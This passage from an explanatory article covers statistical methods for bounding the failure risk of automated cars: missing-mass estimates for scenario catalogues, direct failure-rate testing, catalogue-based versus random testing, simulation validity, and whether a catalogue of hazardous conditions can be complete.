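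If θ is the probability of failure in each scenario, a particular sequence of t independent random scenarios with k failures has probability θ^k(1 − θ)^(t−k). With no failures, the 95% upper limit on θ is therefore about 3/t, the same as the hold-out limit but counting failures instead of new classes. The illustrative target requires θ to be at most one in a billion, which again takes 30 million hours of driving to show.

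The direct method counts failures in both known and unknown conditions, and requires neither a classification nor a value for h. But its result applies to only one version of the car, so after a software change it no longer shows how often the car fails. The missing mass of a catalogue depends only on the traffic and the classes, so a software update does not change it, although h may change.

Zhao and colleagues also give a formula that combines separate tests of each class:

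θ = the sum of (share of driving in class i) × (failure probability in class i).

A developer who adds up failure probabilities only over the classes in the catalogue omits the missing mass times the failure probability in absent classes. That failure probability is at most 1, so the omitted part is at most the missing mass. For StreetWise, the distribution-free limit of 3.7% on the missing mass would leave far too much uncertainty for a target of one in a billion.

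The mathematics is even more closely related when the purpose of testing is to fix faults. Suppose one fault makes the car fail in a share q of all scenarios. The developer tests t random scenarios and, if the fault appears, removes it without creating another. The expected failure probability afterwards is

q(1 − q)^t.

This is what a class of probability q contributes to the expected missing mass after t observations. If a car has several faults that cause failures in different scenarios, the expected risk left after fixing the observed faults is the expected missing mass of the faults. A developer who records all the failures before fixing any faults can therefore apply Good–Turing. With 20 faults that each appeared exactly once in 100,000 random scenarios, the remaining failure probability would be about 20/100,000, or 0.02%. Fixing each fault as soon as it appears would invalidate this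 calculation, because no fault could appear a second time.

Testing every class of scenario equally can find faults that random driving would probably miss. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests and has a catalogue of 100 scenario classes, and that a fault affects 1% of the scenarios in one class. Running 100 tests in every class would miss the fault 37% of the time. If that class makes up 0.1% of driving, 10,000 random scenarios would miss it about 90% of the time, but if it makes up 10%, they would almost certainly find it. Zhao and colleagues use a similar comparison to show that neither approach is always better. If the fault lies in a class missing from the catalogue, however, the catalogue tests cannot find it.

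Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing hundreds of these may reduce the risk less than fixing one fault that often causes failures. For the same reason, the number of missing condition classes is a poor guide to risk.

Simulation makes it practical to run many more tests, but the developer must show that simulated failures occur as often as real ones. In a worked example, Zhao and colleagues test 500 scenarios on the road and 50,000 in a simulator, and allow the simulated and real near-miss rates to differ by up to 2 percentage points. This gives an interval for the real rate of 0.7% to 5.0%, which is useful for near misses but much too wide for rates near one in a billion. They acknowledge that relative error often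 matters more in real safety cases, and that their normal approximation does not hold when failures are very rare.

Like missing-mass estimation, the direct method requires scenarios drawn independently from the distribution of driving that the claim covers. Zhao and colleagues ask how to estimate that distribution when new roads and roadworks keep changing it, and they think testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme reliability. They suggest adding prior evidence through conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable result among all priors consistent with what the developer can justify. They leave open which prior evidence would suit automated cars.

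### Completeness and bounded risk

One objection is that nobody can prove a catalogue contains every hazardous condition, so putting a number on the missing ones gives false assurance. The usual reply is that safety does not require a complete catalogue. ISO defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and according to the 2019 edition of ISO 21448, zero risk is impossible. On this view, a developer needs only a sufficiently low limit on the harm that missing conditions can cause.

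The objection is right that no dataset can be proven complete, since a billion further classes could exist with a negligible total probability. But the hold-out limit on the missing mass is valid for any number of classes, even infinitely many, if the observations are drawn independently from the same distribution as future driving and the labels are correct.

A limit of one in a million requires these assumptions to be almost exactly true. If a new kind of vehicle appears in one of every 100,000 situations after the test, the missing mass can rise from one in a million to 11 in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 between situations in the same one-hour drive would double the 3 million situations needed. The software must also recognise new conditions. To show that it puts fewer than one in a million of them into familiar classes, people would have to check about 3 million situations and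 find no such mistake. At ten seconds each, that would take over 8,000 hours. The charge of false assurance is therefore justified when a developer reports a limit of one in a million based only on the hold-out count.

However, merging classes can lower the missing mass without making the car any safer, because the dangerous situations then fall inside a known class and raise its harm probability. The argument for bounded risk therefore works only if the developer limits the harm from known classes as well as absent ones, using tests that represent the variety within each class.

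A looser limit on the missing mass is easier to defend. A limit of one in 1,000 requires only 3,000 independent hold-out situations with no new class, and a change affecting one situation in 100,000 would raise the limit by only 1%. But to meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 100 situations an hour, the car would have to cause harm in no more than one in a million encounters with conditions absent from its data.
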